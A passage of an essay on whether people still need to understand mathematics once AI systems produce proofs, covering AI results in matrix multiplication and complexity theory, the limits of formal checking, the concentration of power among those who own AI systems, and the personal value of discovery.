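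Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the Lean proof to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 by compressing it as much as they could. Leading mathematicians were starting to understand it. So if nobody understands a proof in its first week, that is weak evidence that nobody ever will. But some theorems may have no short explanation. Mathematicians have simplified the proof of the four-colour theorem, yet half a century later they still need a computer to check its many cases.

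Thurston's view also describes what mathematicians want better than it describes what everyone else wants from them. For example, a bank that uses a cipher mainly needs to know whether anyone can break it.

### Using a result and questioning it

For people who care only about results, the best reason to want understanding is that it helps them solve the next problem. In 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the *unit distance conjecture*, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians including Will Sawin then constructed a counterexample to a different claim. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* says they did almost all of the work themselves, but the AI's refutation directly inspired them. They could not have used the refutation this way if they had known only that the conjecture was false.

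Understanding also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. A proof checker can't check whether a theorem states what people meant, and even the right theorem can mislead someone who doesn't know what it leaves out. In October OpenAI proved that computers can multiply large grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with roughly *n*^2.37 for earlier methods. The exponent describes what happens as the grids grow without limit, and according to a summary that Zvi quotes, nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. A company that multiplies such grids all day might expect the method to save it a lot of money if it didn't know this.

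People sometimes notice things they weren't looking for, as in Matuschak's example of a physician who spots something that a routine examination wasn't meant to test. He is unsure how much biologists will need to know if AI does most of the science, but they will have to know enough to ask meaningful questions. He suspects that this alone might require most of an ordinary course.

This practical case is weaker because AI can also build on its own results. Seven weeks after the October release, OpenAI proved that no method for multiplying grids can improve on the exponent of 2.25. People had barely begun to work through the earlier proofs. If AI systems can apply a result to the next problem faster than people can read it, human understanding may add little to progress on questions that people have already stated clearly.

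People's understanding still seems to matter for finding new questions. People had been working on most of the 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, and *If AI Can Kill Math* argues that mathematicians come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI settles the old ones too quickly, people may not develop the judgment to pose good new ones. Thurston's experience with foliations makes this more believable. AI was worse at choosing questions than at working on them in 2026 tests, but it may learn to pose good ones too.

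The practical case also doesn't require many people to understand any one result. Nearly everyone who uses encrypted websites does so without knowing number theory, relying on the few specialists who do. Those specialists need successors, and the shared stock of knowledge can shrink if too few people learn from them, but that is a reason to train some people in each subject rather than everyone.

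People may still need the specialists even if an AI can explain any result when somebody asks. Moshkovitz's evening with Astra is good evidence that such explanations can help, but she knew which component of the proof to ask about and could tell that the answer was reasonable. Lean checks the formal proof but not the AI's plain-English explanation of it, so the explanation can be wrong even when the proof is correct.

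A person can also follow an explanation without being able to use it. The abilities Hills describes suggest a simple test, which is to ask the person about a different case without the AI's help. Someone who has read a summary of VP ≠ VNP could be asked whether it holds in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A reader who can work this out has understood something about the theorem that a reader who has to ask the AI again has not. For many purposes, though, asking again is enough.

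### Who has power over the machines?

Understanding may also matter because people who don't understand the systems they depend on can lose power to those who do. Ivan Illich argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that people should be able to use their tools for their own purposes. When only professionals can run a tool, everyone else becomes a customer who has to take what the professionals offer. In *Technopoly* (1992), Neil Postman warned that those who master a new technology gain power over those who don't, and an undeserved reputation for wisdom.

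Matuschak applies both arguments to AI. If people hand over all technical knowledge, he writes, a small elite may decide how everyone lives, so people might want to keep some of that knowledge just to have a say in their own future. In his notes *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, he asks whether people could stay independent by keeping a small "preserve" of knowledge, such as philosophy and great literature, and leaving the rest to machines. He doubts it, because they would then have no say in technical matters, where more and more of the power lies.

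Based on several sources, Aaronson is almost certain that AI companies hold unreleased results that threaten ciphers now in use. If he is right, a few companies know which ciphers they could break, while the people who rely on those ciphers don't know which ones are vulnerable.

But this example can also be used against the argument. The companies' advantage comes from having the results, and a course in cryptography wouldn't give anyone else access to them. Someone who fully understood the published proof of VP ≠ VNP would still have no control over the internal Anthropic model that found it. Power often depends more on owning a system than on understanding it. And people who couldn't run a nuclear reactor still have some control over the company that runs one, through elections, courts and inspectors.

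Inspectors have to understand reactors, though, and they are of little use if they all work for the company. So the political case best supports having experts outside the AI companies who can examine what the companies do and explain it in public. That takes far fewer people than Illich had in mind. Voters would still have to decide which experts to believe. They can ask whom an expert works for without understanding any proofs, and Hardwig thought that in such disputes laypeople can seldom do better than ask who is competent and who has an interest in the answer.

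### Doing it oneself

People also want to understand some things for their own sake. Matuschak mentions the enjoyment of playing the cello oneself and the pleasure of being able to picture a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube.

Researchers who lost their problems to AI in 2026 had mixed feelings. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes how OpenAI's results reached a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a student, which led to some of his proudest work. He had admired earlier AI results from a distance, but these affected him personally. He writes that he cares deeply about the answers, and AI gives him them sooner but takes away the chance to find them himself. Moshkovitz could at least feel vindicated, since many of her colleagues had doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true.

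People can still do mathematics for pleasure when machines are better at it, just as they still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. AI might let more people enjoy difficult subjects, as Matuschak hopes, because a beginner with a patient tutor can get further than one with only a textbook.

The comparison with chess leaves out the pleasure researchers took in discovery. A chess player wants to beat the person across the board, and the existence of stronger computers doesn't change that. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem usually wants to find something nobody knew, and it is hard to keep wanting this if a machine may find the answer next week. She can still enjoy understanding the answer, but she will less often have the pleasure of discovering it.

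The personal case is also a weak reason for telling other people what to learn. Someone who loves the cello has a good reason to practise, but her neighbour, who would rather garden, doesn't. The personal case can justify giving children a taste of many subjects, since they can't choose what they have never tried. It is less likely to persuade taxpayers to pay thousands of mathematicians for work a machine can do. Taxpayers already pay for orchestras even though recordings are nearly free, but for far fewer musicians than would like the job.
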